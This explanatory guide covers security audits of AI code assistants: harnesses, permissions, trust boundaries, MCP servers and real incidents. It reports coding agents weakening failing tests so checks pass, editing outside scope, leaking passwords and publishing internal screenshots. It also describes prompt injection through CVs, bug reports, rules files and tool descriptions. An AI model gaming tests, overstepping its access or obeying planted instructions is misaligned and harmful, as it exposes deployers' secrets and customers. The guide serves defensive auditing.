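# Security audits of AI code assistants: what they cover and how they are done

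## What is an AI code assistant, and what is a security audit of one?

An AI code assistant is software that uses a language model to suggest, write, change or review code. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some assistants only complete the line a programmer is typing, while others, called coding agents, also edit files, run commands and call outside tools over many steps. A security audit of an assistant systematically examines the risks of using it, including flaws in its own software and in the code it produces, and judges the evidence against stated criteria.

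Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 30,000 people, 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the results may not represent developers worldwide, because the respondents volunteered and many came through Stack Overflow's own website and mailing list.

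### One request, step by step

When a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal in a project's folder and types "fix this issue" with a link to a bug report, two pieces of software share the work. The model is a language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers and only takes in text and produces text. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Product names make the two easy to confuse. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from autumn 2026, points out that "Claude Code" names a harness and "Claude Fable 5" a model.

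The harness first gathers the context, meaning everything the model will read for the task. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) lists what Codex puts there before the developer's request: base instructions for the model, a definition of every available tool, a description of the file and network limits, the current folder, and any standing instructions from the user. Many of these standing instructions are in a rules file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the repository (the project's store of code and its history). A rules file might tell the agent which tests to run after each edit. Some of the tools may come from outside programs called MCP servers, which offer them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect an assistant to other services. One MCP server might let the agent read the bug tracker, and another might let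 it query a database.

Next, the harness sends all of this to the provider's API, the interface through which other programs reach the model. The provider's server arranges the pieces, adds a system message whose content the provider controls, and runs the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file, running a command, or replacing lines in a file. In this example, the first request is probably to fetch the bug report. The model cannot carry out these requests itself, and nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts.

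Before it acts, the harness checks the request against its permission settings. It may run the call, refuse it or ask the developer. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves file edits and shell commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists "auto" as the default mode in current versions for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In this mode, a classifier (an automatic filter) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. When a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

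If the check passes, the tool runs. A command normally runs on the developer's machine with the developer's own access, so the agent can do whatever the developer could do from the command line. A sandbox uses operating-system limits to restrict the access that the assistant's commands have to files, the network and processes. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. An auditor who finds the sandbox switched on in a settings file therefore can't yet conclude that the database connection is restricted.

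The harness adds the result, such as a list of failed tests, to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. In an example from Anthropic, the agent repairs a file with three failing tests in four rounds: it runs the tests, reads the two relevant files, makes edits and reruns the tests, and then reports. Larger jobs take dozens of calls. Codex resends the conversation with every request, so the contents of a file that the agent read in round two are normally sent to the provider again in each later round, until the harness condenses the history to save space.

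### From completing lines to running commands

Code completion is much older than language models. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that manages large IT systems for justice and security, traces it back about 30 years to Microsoft's IntelliSense. The report dates the paradigm shift to 2020, with a completion tool built on a model trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Chat interfaces followed, then tools that read a whole repository instead of one open file. Claude Code and similar agents began to appear in early 2025.

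The agency sorts the security risks into an output layer (the model writes insecure code), an input layer (the model processes sensitive code and data) and an agent layer (autonomous action opens new ways to attack). Completion tools already had the output and input risks, but a bad completion did no harm until a programmer accepted it and somebody ran the program.

An agent can do harm while it is working on a task, for example by installing a malicious package or running the wrong command against a live database. Users can undo only some of this damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but according to Anthropic, those copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

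Some of these risks arise without an attacker. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, warns of agents that delete or weaken a failing test so that the automatic checks pass. It also warns of edits outside the scope of the request, which reviewers miss because they are looking at the change they asked for.

If an attacker compromises the context of an agent that has full developer permissions and approves its own actions, OWASP treats this as equivalent to compromising a developer's workstation. Agents in a company's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases its software, can be even riskier because they may have access to secrets belonging to the whole organisation while they process changes proposed by strangers.

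### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that most sets assistants apart from older software. In this attack, the model follows text in its context as an instruction, although the user did not give it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model follows it.

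In the "fix this issue" request, the bug report plays the same role as the CV. Almost anyone can file a report on a public project, and the agent will read it because the developer asked it to. Web pages, error messages and the descriptions that MCP servers attach to their tools can carry instructions in the same way. Rules files deserve particular suspicion because an instruction planted in one influences every later session, not just the current task.

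Programmers have largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. They use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input as a command.

A language model has no such separation. The base instructions, the rules file, the bug report and the developer's sentence all reach it as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text coded as numbers), and the model predicts the next token from that sequence. The messages are labeled with roles. Bolin describes four, from "system" at the top to "assistant" at the bottom, that indicate how much weight each message should have. But a label is just a further hint to the model, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that a low-ranking message cannot override a high-ranking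 one.

Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize the real instructions, marking outside text as data, and trying to detect injection attempts. Testers have to measure how much this helps in each system. David C doubts that these measures can fully solve the problem, and sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He suggests instead treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. On this view, designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and enforce limits in ordinary code outside the model.

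Following that advice, an auditor examines the agent's permissions, its sandbox and the credentials it can reach, because these determine what happens when a planted instruction works. Evidence that the model ignored a hundred such instructions is useful, but it doesn't show what the next one could do if the model followed it.

### What makes a check an audit

An audit starts with written criteria and ends with evidence that another person could examine. For example, OWASP advises companies to require explicit approval for any change to a rules file. An auditor might turn that into a testable criterion: no change to AGENTS.md enters the main version of the code without approval from a named reviewer. The auditor then inspects the repository's settings and every change to the file over six months. If two of thirty changes went in unapproved, the auditor would report that as a finding and cite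 the two changes as evidence.

An audit's conclusion applies only to the versions, settings and dates that the auditor examined. This limit matters more for assistants than for most software, because the harness, the model and the provider's server-side instructions can each change independently.

Several neighbouring activities go under the same name in conversation:

- A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission. The testers report the ways in that they found within the time and scope they had. A clean report leaves open whatever they did not try.
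- A red-team exercise gives the attackers a goal, such as getting hold of a particular credential, and lets them choose the route. Often the defenders do not know about it in advance, so it also tests whether anyone notices. AI companies use the term more loosely, for almost any attempt to make a model misbehave.
- A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In SWE-bench, which eu-LISA describes, the model receives a repository and a real problem report from GitHub and has to produce a change that resolves it.
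- A certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. It normally rests on an audit, but the customer may see only the certificate, and its scope may be the vendor's internal processes and not the assistant as the customer has set it up.

Penetration tests and red-team exercises can both supply evidence for an audit. Benchmark scores, even on security benchmarks, are weaker evidence than they look because they often describe the model and not the product around it. The slides from UT Austin report an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness, the software around the model. The experiment measured competence, but there is little reason to expect security to depend less on the harness, which contains the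 permission checks.

"AI security audit" can also mean using an assistant to search a company's code for flaws, rather than examining the assistant itself. The two overlap when a company has an assistant review proposed code changes automatically. Such a review bot reads text from outsiders and may hold credentials, so an audit of the assistant should cover it like any other agent. OWASP advises against accepting the bot's approval in place of a human reviewer's.

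### Who audits, and what each can see

The vendor, the company that supplies the assistant, can examine more of the product than anyone else. It has access to the harness's source code, the server-side instructions and its own service logs. If it also makes the model, it can examine the model's internals and the records of its training data. It can see much less of how any one customer has set up the assistant, such as which MCP servers are connected, which credentials are stored on the developers' machines and who may edit the rules files.

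The vendor of a code assistant is often two companies, one that makes the harness and one that trains the model. Codex can send its requests to any service that implements the same interface, and GitHub Copilot lets users choose among models from several providers. The harness maker may then know no more about the model's training data than its customers do.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the assistant, can see its own settings and repositories, and more of the assistant's traffic than people tend to assume. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. OWASP suggests using request logging or a network proxy, a relay for outgoing traffic, to inspect what a tool sends to the provider. Codex's harness is open source, so a deployer can read how it builds a request. The deployer cannot inspect the model or the system message on the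 provider's server. The local record is also incomplete, since Codex receives some of the model's reasoning as a readable summary alongside an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt.

An independent firm can examine only what its client gives it access to. A vendor that hires the firm may provide source code and staff interviews that no customer could obtain. If a deployer hires it, the firm has roughly the same access as the deployer, but it brings experience from other clients and some independence from the people who chose the tool. The firm's access therefore tells a reader more about what an audit covers than its independence does. Even a thorough review of a vendor's source code may not cover the settings a particular customer uses.

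## What should the audit cover?

An auditor can work out the scope from a threat model, a written account of what the company needs to protect, who might attack it and how. Without one, the scope tends to depend on whatever evidence is easiest to get, such as a vendor's certificate.

### Assets and attackers

A company that writes software with an assistant has four main assets to protect. Its source code may contain trade secrets and shows attackers where the product is weak. Its credentials, such as passwords and API keys, give access to other systems. Its build pipeline turns code changes into releases and usually holds credentials of its own. The fourth asset is the shipped product, because its flaws reach customers, who had no say in whether the company used an assistant.

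Assistants also leave copies of these assets in unexpected places. Foma (2026) points out in a blog note that an agent has to see credentials to act on a company's systems, so any record of what it saw may contain them. Claude Code, for example, saves commands that the user has approved with "don't ask again", including any passwords in them. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public GitHub repositories. The list of assets should therefore include transcripts, saved approvals and debugging files.

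*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks outside attackers by what they can do. The least capable can only place text where an agent may read it, such as in a bug report or on a web page. More capable attackers can also publish tools, such as MCP servers or editor extensions, and the most capable can tamper with network traffic as well. Attackers may aim to steal data, insert malicious code, disrupt work or keep access for later. A private repository with no outside contributors is much less exposed than a public one, although its agent may still read web pages and the documentation of outside packages.

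This ranking leaves out insiders and anyone who has already broken into the vendor or one of its suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, gives a hypothetical example of an insider attack. A malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the employee lacks those permissions.

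A threat model should include the agent's own mistakes, because they can cause harm without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read far more of the machine's settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords. OWASP lists the agent itself alongside outside threats.

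### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that should not simply rely on each other. In its 2026 cheat sheet, OWASP draws the agent in the middle of a diagram, with boundaries between it and five others:

- The developer either approves the agent's actions one by one or lets them run automatically. The auditor needs to find out which of these happens in practice.
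- For repository content, such as issues, proposed changes and the release notes of outside packages, the auditor's main question is who can write to each source.
- The model provider receives code and other context. OWASP warns that telling Git to ignore a file does not stop an assistant from reading it, because assistants read directly from the disk. The contents of the repository are therefore a poor guide to what the provider receives.
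- The operator of an MCP server can change what a tool does after the company has approved it, so an old approval is weak evidence.
- An agent may run inside the build pipeline, or may edit the files that control it from a developer's laptop.

Several companies may handle the same data, although the diagram shows the model provider as one party. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, describes an attack that began when someone obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks. According to Foma, the key gave access to a shared store of transcripts from coding sessions, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models. A few transcripts contained credentials, which the attacker used to eventually reach Cursor's internal systems. The attacker then placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's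 extension marketplace, where it was available for about eleven hours. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor.

Cursor's customers could not have tested how Fireworks protected the key, but they could have checked their own privacy settings, since the transcripts came only from sessions outside Cursor's Privacy Mode. They could also have searched their own session records for credentials and asked which suppliers held copies of those records. A threat model should therefore include a boundary between the vendor and its suppliers, and another where developers download the assistant and its extensions.

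### The scope in one table

In an audit proposal, "the codebase" could mean the assistant's own code or the code it works on. The assistant's own code normally comes from the vendor, and a flaw in it could let an attacker take over the tool. The code it works on belongs to the deployer and may contain passwords or planted instructions. A company that receives a clean report on one can easily assume the report covers the other, so the scope should name both.

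| Part | Question asked | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase: the assistant's own | Can an attacker exploit flaws in the harness or its components? | Source code, component list, record of past vulnerabilities | Vendor, or anyone if the code is open source | Code review, static analysis (searching code for flaws without running it), penetration test |
| Codebase: the code it works on | What could the assistant leak from the repository, and what there could mislead it? | Files, change history, list of people who can write to it | Deployer | Scan for secrets, search for suspicious instructions |
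| APIs and tool connections | What can each connection read, change or send, and with whose authority? | List of MCP servers and versions, tool descriptions, credential permissions | Deployer, vendor and the operators of the MCP servers | Compare approved connections with those in use, attempt calls that should fail |
| Configuration | Do the settings in force match the policy, and who can change them? | Permission and sandbox settings, rules files, history of changes | Deployer, with the vendor holding server-side settings | Inspect a sample of machines, attempt an action that the policy forbids |
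| Interactions | What enters the context, what leaves the company, and can an outsider's text steer the agent? | Transcripts, network logs, retention terms, list of suppliers | Deployer for local records, vendor and model provider for the rest | Plant harmless test instructions and canary secrets (fake credentials that reveal any leak or use) |
| Outputs | Is the code secure, and can it ship without independent review? | Sample of changes, scan results, approval records | Deployer | Static analysis, human review, attempt to merge an unapproved change |
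| Training data | Where did the data come from, on what terms, and could someone have tampered with it? | Provenance and filtering records, contract terms | The company that trained the model | Review of documents, tests of the model's behaviour |

Auditors can find detailed criteria in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which lists 191 testable requirements for all kinds of AI systems. *付録 C*, a Japanese edition of its appendix on AI-assisted coding, narrows these to development work. It requires a threat model for each coding tool and, for more assurance, analysis of the tool's local components and checks on the encryption, access control and logging of the vendor's online service.

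The training-data row is the hardest for a deployer to fill in, because deployers can rarely see what went into the model and behavioural tests are only a partial substitute. Whether the deployer's own code may become training data is much easier to find out, usually from the contract and the account settings. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, guidance for its own developers, says that most proprietary assistants on free or personal licences record prompts and responses to train the provider's models. It adds that experimental features may come under different terms from the rest of a product.

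### The inventory

Before testing anything in the table, the auditor needs a list of the assistants used in the company, including any that staff installed without approval. The official list is likely to be incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports a March 2026 survey of 831 software engineers and operations staff, in which 97% used AI coding tools but only 30% had a fully governed approach to overseeing them. Most teams ran more than one assistant. BetaNews' *81 percent of security teams lack visibility into AI coding* reports another survey, in which 81% of respondents lacked visibility into how their organisations used AI.

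ITPro's *Shadow AI is creeping its way into software development* reports, citing the software company Harness, that 52% of developers don't use tools approved by their IT department. Companies that sell security or development products commissioned these surveys and have an interest in making the problem look large. Even so, an auditor would be unwise to assume a particular company is an exception, and checking takes little effort.

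No single search finds every assistant in use. Purchase records and the vendor's administration page show the official licences but miss personal accounts. A list of installed programs and editor plugins catches more. It is worth checking closely because the UK Government warns that many assistant plugins are of undisclosed or unvetted origin. The auditor can also search repositories for rules files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, .cursorrules and .github/copilot-instructions.md. A match shows that somebody once set up an assistant, but not that anyone still uses it. Network logs can show current traffic to model providers, but only from machines and connections that the company monitors. Review bots may appear only in the files that define the build pipeline.

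The auditor should also ask developers which AI tools they use. They will probably answer more honestly if the company has promised not to punish them for what they disclose. The UK Government lists unregulated use as a risk of banning or delaying these tools. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) tells public bodies to start by setting policies that cover tools already in informal use and identifying the key assets at risk.

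Each entry in the inventory needs the product name and version, the model and its provider, the type of account, the machine or pipeline where the assistant runs, the MCP servers and credentials it can reach, and a person responsible for it. A product name alone is not much use, because an entry such as "Claude Code, 40 users" could describe 40 people who approve every command, or 39 such people and a bot that can publish releases.

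The inventory soon goes out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent that isn't in it. An auditor can test this by picking running agents and looking them up in the registry, since starting from the registry would miss unregistered agents.

### How deep to go

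Few companies have the resources to examine every installation thoroughly. An assistant's access indicates its risk better than its product name does, because the same product can have different access on a laptop than in a pipeline.

Code completion in an editor needs the lightest audit. Maloyan and Namiot describe the attack surface of early completion tools as limited to manipulated output and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave later. An auditor should also consider what the tool sends to its provider. The audit mostly involves checking the contract, the files the tool may read, and the review its suggestions get before release.

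Every row of the table applies to an agent on a laptop. The auditor should inspect the active settings on a sample of machines, test how the agent responds to planted instructions, and list the accounts and credentials it can use, including the developer's personal accounts.

The audit should examine each agent with pipeline credentials individually, because a single successful attack may let the attacker change what customers install. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes how the researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that text from an outsider could lead to the theft of the credentials used to publish Cline, a popular coding assistant. The auditor should trace every credential such an agent has and confirm by testing that the agent can't approve or release its own work. The AISVS appendix forbids agents from doing so even at the lowest of its three levels.

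The rest of the audit can use those levels too. OWASP intends level 1 for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. It leaves the risk assessment to the user. A reasonable starting point is level 1 for code completion tools, level 2 for agents that run on a laptop, and level 3 for agents with pipeline credentials. Sensitive code would justify a higher level. For example, a completion tool that sends a bank's payment code to an outside provider probably belongs at level 2.

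An assistant's level should change when its access does. For example, if a developer connects a laptop agent to the production database, the earlier assessment no longer applies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises companies to extend an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and each new phase is a good time to reconsider the depth of the audit.

### Does it matter which assistant a company uses?

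Sources disagree about how much of an audit should concern the assistant itself. The UK Government says that the closer a company's development and deployment systems are to good practice, the "less concern" it should have about the specific use of assistants. It recommends protecting the main version of the code from unreviewed changes, keeping production secrets separate, releasing software in stages, running thorough tests and vulnerability scans, and working in the open. If these measures would stop a bad change from any source, the auditor can spend less time on the assistant.

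The GDS guidance distinguishes between products by telling developers to use trusted vendors and business contracts, but it deals mainly with code completion and chat. Computer Weekly's *GDS publishes guidance on AI coding assistants* reports that the guidance followed a four-month trial in which more than 1,000 government developers used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. They edited or discarded the rest, whereas many agents work with less human intervention.

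On the other side, *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, says that companies should explicitly include assistants' workflows and outside connections in their threat models. It recommends vetting MCP servers and rules files as carefully as outside code libraries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre agrees with part of each position. It wants companies to manage AI security within their existing frameworks, but says that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

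A leak at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, supports the UK Government's position. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's coding agents committed a credential to a public repository. The credential gave access to a private store of customer prompts, which an intruder downloaded. People made this mistake long before agents existed, and the remedies don't depend on the assistant. A company can keep such credentials out of the development environment and block any change that contains one. Together AI would have needed to apply both remedies to test data as well as production systems, because the store held samples collected for testing. Working in a public repository did not prevent the leak.

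The screenshot leaks described in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) are harder to reconcile with that position. Developers had asked agents to show that user interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for proposed changes only through a browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some published the screenshots in public repositories instead. Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames.

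At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The manufacturer's security team did not notice because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and outside the company's GitHub organisation. Protecting the main branch and separating secrets would not have prevented this, because the agent could post the screenshots without merging anything or using a production password.

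The UK Government also tells developers never to handle sensitive production data in development environments, a conventional precaution that could have kept real billing records off the screen. It would not have protected the screenshots of unreleased features that Glow Labs found elsewhere. The leaks show that the risk is real, but not how common it is, because Markovic does not report how many agents handled the same task safely.

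The UK Government's argument is most convincing for completion tools, whose suggestions have to pass through a person and then the company's normal checks. An audit of an agent should also cover those checks, and can sensibly start with them because they limit the damage from any tool. But an agent can also act outside the repository and the pipeline, so the auditor has to examine where it can publish or send data, and whose accounts it can use to do so.

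## How are the assistant's own software, APIs and tool connections examined?

Auditors usually start with the client, the program installed on the developer's machine. It contains the harness and often other components, such as an editor, a browser and an updater. Ordinary flaws in this software can let an attacker in even if the model never follows a planted instruction, and most methods for finding them are older than AI assistants.

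### Source code and components

If the client is open source, as Codex's harness is, the auditor can read how it checks permissions, stores credentials and starts other programs. But developers install a compiled program, so the auditor also needs evidence that the vendor built it from the published source. If the client is closed source, a deployer can still search the installed files for embedded addresses and credentials, and watch which files the program opens and which servers it contacts. Watching the program only shows what it did during the test.

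Much of a client is code that the vendor did not write. The auditor should ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components and their versions, and compare it with public records of vulnerabilities, many of which have a public identifier called a CVE. The editors Cursor and Windsurf include a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. OX Security, a security vendor, counted at least 94 exploitable vulnerabilities in the copies these editors used at the time. Trail of Bits also warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that many browsers with built-in agents run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An auditor would still need to check which of these flaws an attacker could reach in the company's own setup.

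A component list can also reveal that several products share a flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in a program shared by Amazon Q's plugins for four editors. In versions of the program before 1.65.0, a malicious project could run commands automatically once the user had accepted the workspace trust prompt, which is used to confirm that a repository is safe for the tool to act in. A component list that records only the plugin versions might not show whether the shared program is up to date.

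### Releases and updates

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q extension for the VS Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub access token (a credential used in place of a password) with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Customers received the malicious code, but a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0.

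A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Auditors should check signatures, but a signature would not have helped here because the vendor's own process produced the bad release. It might have helped against the malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, which did not come from Anthropic's build process.

An auditor working for the vendor should therefore trace how a code change becomes a release: who can make the change, who has to approve it, and which credentials the build system holds. A deployer usually can't test this, but it can test how it would respond to a compromised release. AWS published a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) of version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove every copy, including modified versions of the extension. A company can only follow that advice if it knows which versions its developers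 have installed.

The auditor should also check whether a vendor has revised its account of an incident. In the first version of the bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that end users were not affected. On 25 July, AWS updated the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had gone out with the extension.

Automatic updates spread a malicious release as quickly as a security fix. Some companies may want to hold back new versions for a few days so that others discover any problems first. This leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, unless the company can identify the security fixes and install those immediately.

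### Browsers built into the client

Many assistants now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools and named the pattern EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. The vendors had loosened the restrictions in their browsers to make them more useful to the agent, and the researchers found that one of the three rules failed in each tool.

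| Tool | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Use a web page to get the agent to run a command after one keypress | No reply to the researchers | Fix released on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show the user and the agent a false web address | GitHub fixed the flaw before the researchers reported it | Fix released on 13 October |
| OpenAI Codex | Use a local file to read other files on the machine and send them out | No reply to the researchers, but OpenAI told The Register it was working on a fix | No fix |
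| VS Code | Same as Codex | Microsoft declined the report, citing workspace trust | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | Same as Codex | Anthropic declined the report, but accepted an equivalent one filed a day later by another company | Unclear |

The dates and most of the vendor responses come from Cornelißen's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), which points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. But the fixes in Cursor and Copilot, and Anthropic's acceptance of the second report, suggest that the flaws are real. In the Cursor test, the sandbox did not reliably stop the attack.

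Microsoft says the workspace trust prompt already protects this boundary. Gal Weizman of Forever Security replies that developers almost always accept the prompt, because the tool is unusable otherwise, and that it therefore "provides zero protection to the user". An auditor doesn't have to settle whether this counts as a vulnerability. If the company's criterion is that a project must not be able to read files outside its own folder, a project that can do so is a finding.

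Some flaws are also missing from public vulnerability records. According to Cornelißen, Cursor released its fix without a security advisory and without saying which version contained it. An auditor who compared the installed version with a list of CVEs would have missed the problem, and a company that delays all updates except security fixes would not have known to install this one early.

### Credentials and the API address

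The client normally authenticates to the provider's API with an API key, which may stay valid for months, or with a session token that it receives when the developer logs in. Anyone who copies either one may be able to use the associated account, so the auditor should find out where the client stores it and which other programs can read it. The operating system's credential store is usually a better place than a plain text file.

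Audits should test editor extensions separately. SQ Magazine reported that flaws in Cursor exposed API keys and session tokens to malicious extensions. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), some of the flaws still had no fix in April 2026. An auditor can put a canary secret where the assistant stores its key and check whether a harmless test extension can read it.

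The auditor should then compare what each credential permits with what the assistant needs. A key for sending requests to a model should not be able to create more keys or fetch other users' transcripts. Settings pages can be misleading, so the auditor should also try a few calls that ought to fail. The same test applies to build systems, where it could have revealed that the Amazon Q token allowed changes to the extension's code. The auditor should also revoke a test credential and confirm that it stops working.

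Even a well-protected key can leak if an attacker can change the address to which the client sends it. Clients often let users set this address, for example to route requests through a company gateway that logs them. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes such a flaw in Claude Code. A malicious repository could include a settings file that replaced the address of Anthropic's API with one the attacker controlled. When a developer opened the repository, Claude Code read the file and sent requests to the new address before showing the workspace trust prompt. Those requests could include the developer's API key.

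The flaw was that the client acted on a repository's settings before the developer had decided whether to trust them. Encryption would not have prevented the attack, because it protects data on its way to a server, and here the attacker owned the server.

HackerNoon's *Claude Code Security Analysis* (2026) credits Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of Check Point Research with discovering the flaw. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. Users with standard automatic updates received the fix, and Anthropic advised everyone else to install that version or a later one. An assessment attached to the CVE record on 21 January 2026 listed no known exploitation.

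An auditor should confirm that no machine still runs an older version, and then test the company's other assistants for the same kind of flaw. The test uses a canary key to check that no request reaches an unapproved address before the user decides whether to trust the repository. The auditor should test behavior after that decision separately, because the record covers only requests sent before the prompt. If a trusted repository can still change the address, the company may want to lock the address centrally or block unapproved ones on its network.

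### How to audit an MCP server

An MCP server may be a program on the developer's machine or a service that somebody else runs. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, explain that the protocol leaves most security measures to each server, including input checks and limits on what one tool can do with another's results. Its authorisation scheme is optional. An auditor who has approved one MCP server has therefore learned very little about the next. For each one, the audit should cover:

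- Code: The auditor traces each tool to the function that carries out the request, and checks whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a shell command or a database query. For a remote service, the deployer may have to rely on the operator's own evidence.
- Tool descriptions: The auditor compares each description with what the tool does and looks for planted instructions, such as text addressed to the model that has nothing to do with the tool's purpose. Finding out whether a particular client would follow such text takes a live test.
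- Pinned definitions: Pinning means recording the approved version of something and rejecting any other. The client or a gateway can store a hash of each tool's name, description and parameters, and ask for a new approval when the hash changes. The auditor tests this by changing a description on a test server. Pinning a remote server's definitions does not pin its code.
- Malformed input: The auditor sends broken messages, oversized values and file paths outside the permitted folder, and checks that the server refuses them.
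- Permissions: The auditor lists the files, networks and credentials that the server can reach, and removes any that its tools don't need.

An MCP server's permissions matter even if all its tools are harmless, because a local server normally runs with the developer's own access. Knostic, a company that sells protection for coding agents, showed that a malicious server could alter the code of Cursor's built-in browser, which Cursor did not verify. An auditor who reviews only the server's tools could miss this, since the server can change files on the machine without the model calling a tool.

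### What large scans have found

Two studies from 2026 scanned public MCP servers in bulk. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, analysed 222 servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Static analysis tools search each server's code for possible weaknesses. Two of the tools, CodeQL and Joern, examined all the servers, and a scanner from Cisco examined some of them.
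2. The pipeline prepares risk ratings from two public catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of attack patterns.
3. It removes duplicate findings and assigns each remaining one to a type of weakness in the catalogue.
4. It calculates a risk score for each type of weakness and combines these into a score for each server.

The score for a type of weakness is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. Likelihood is the catalogues' rating for attack multiplied by their rating for exploitation and by the number of development phases in which the weakness can arise. Impact is the typical severity multiplied by the number of kinds of harm. A server's score depends on the scores of its weaknesses and, less strongly, on its number of findings.

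The researchers found at least one weakness in 191 of the 222 servers (86%) and recorded 15,962 findings in total. Missing authorisation accounted for 30% of the findings, exposure of sensitive information for 16% and missing authentication for 15%. Of the 191 servers, 48% were rated "High" risk and 18% "Very High".

The researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest server in the sample received 0 and the highest 100, then divided the scale into five equal bands. "High" therefore describes where a server falls within this sample, not how likely it is to be attacked. The ratings are also assigned by type of weakness, regardless of where it occurs. Missing authentication is serious in a server that anyone on the internet can reach, but may matter little in one that only accepts messages from a program on the same laptop.

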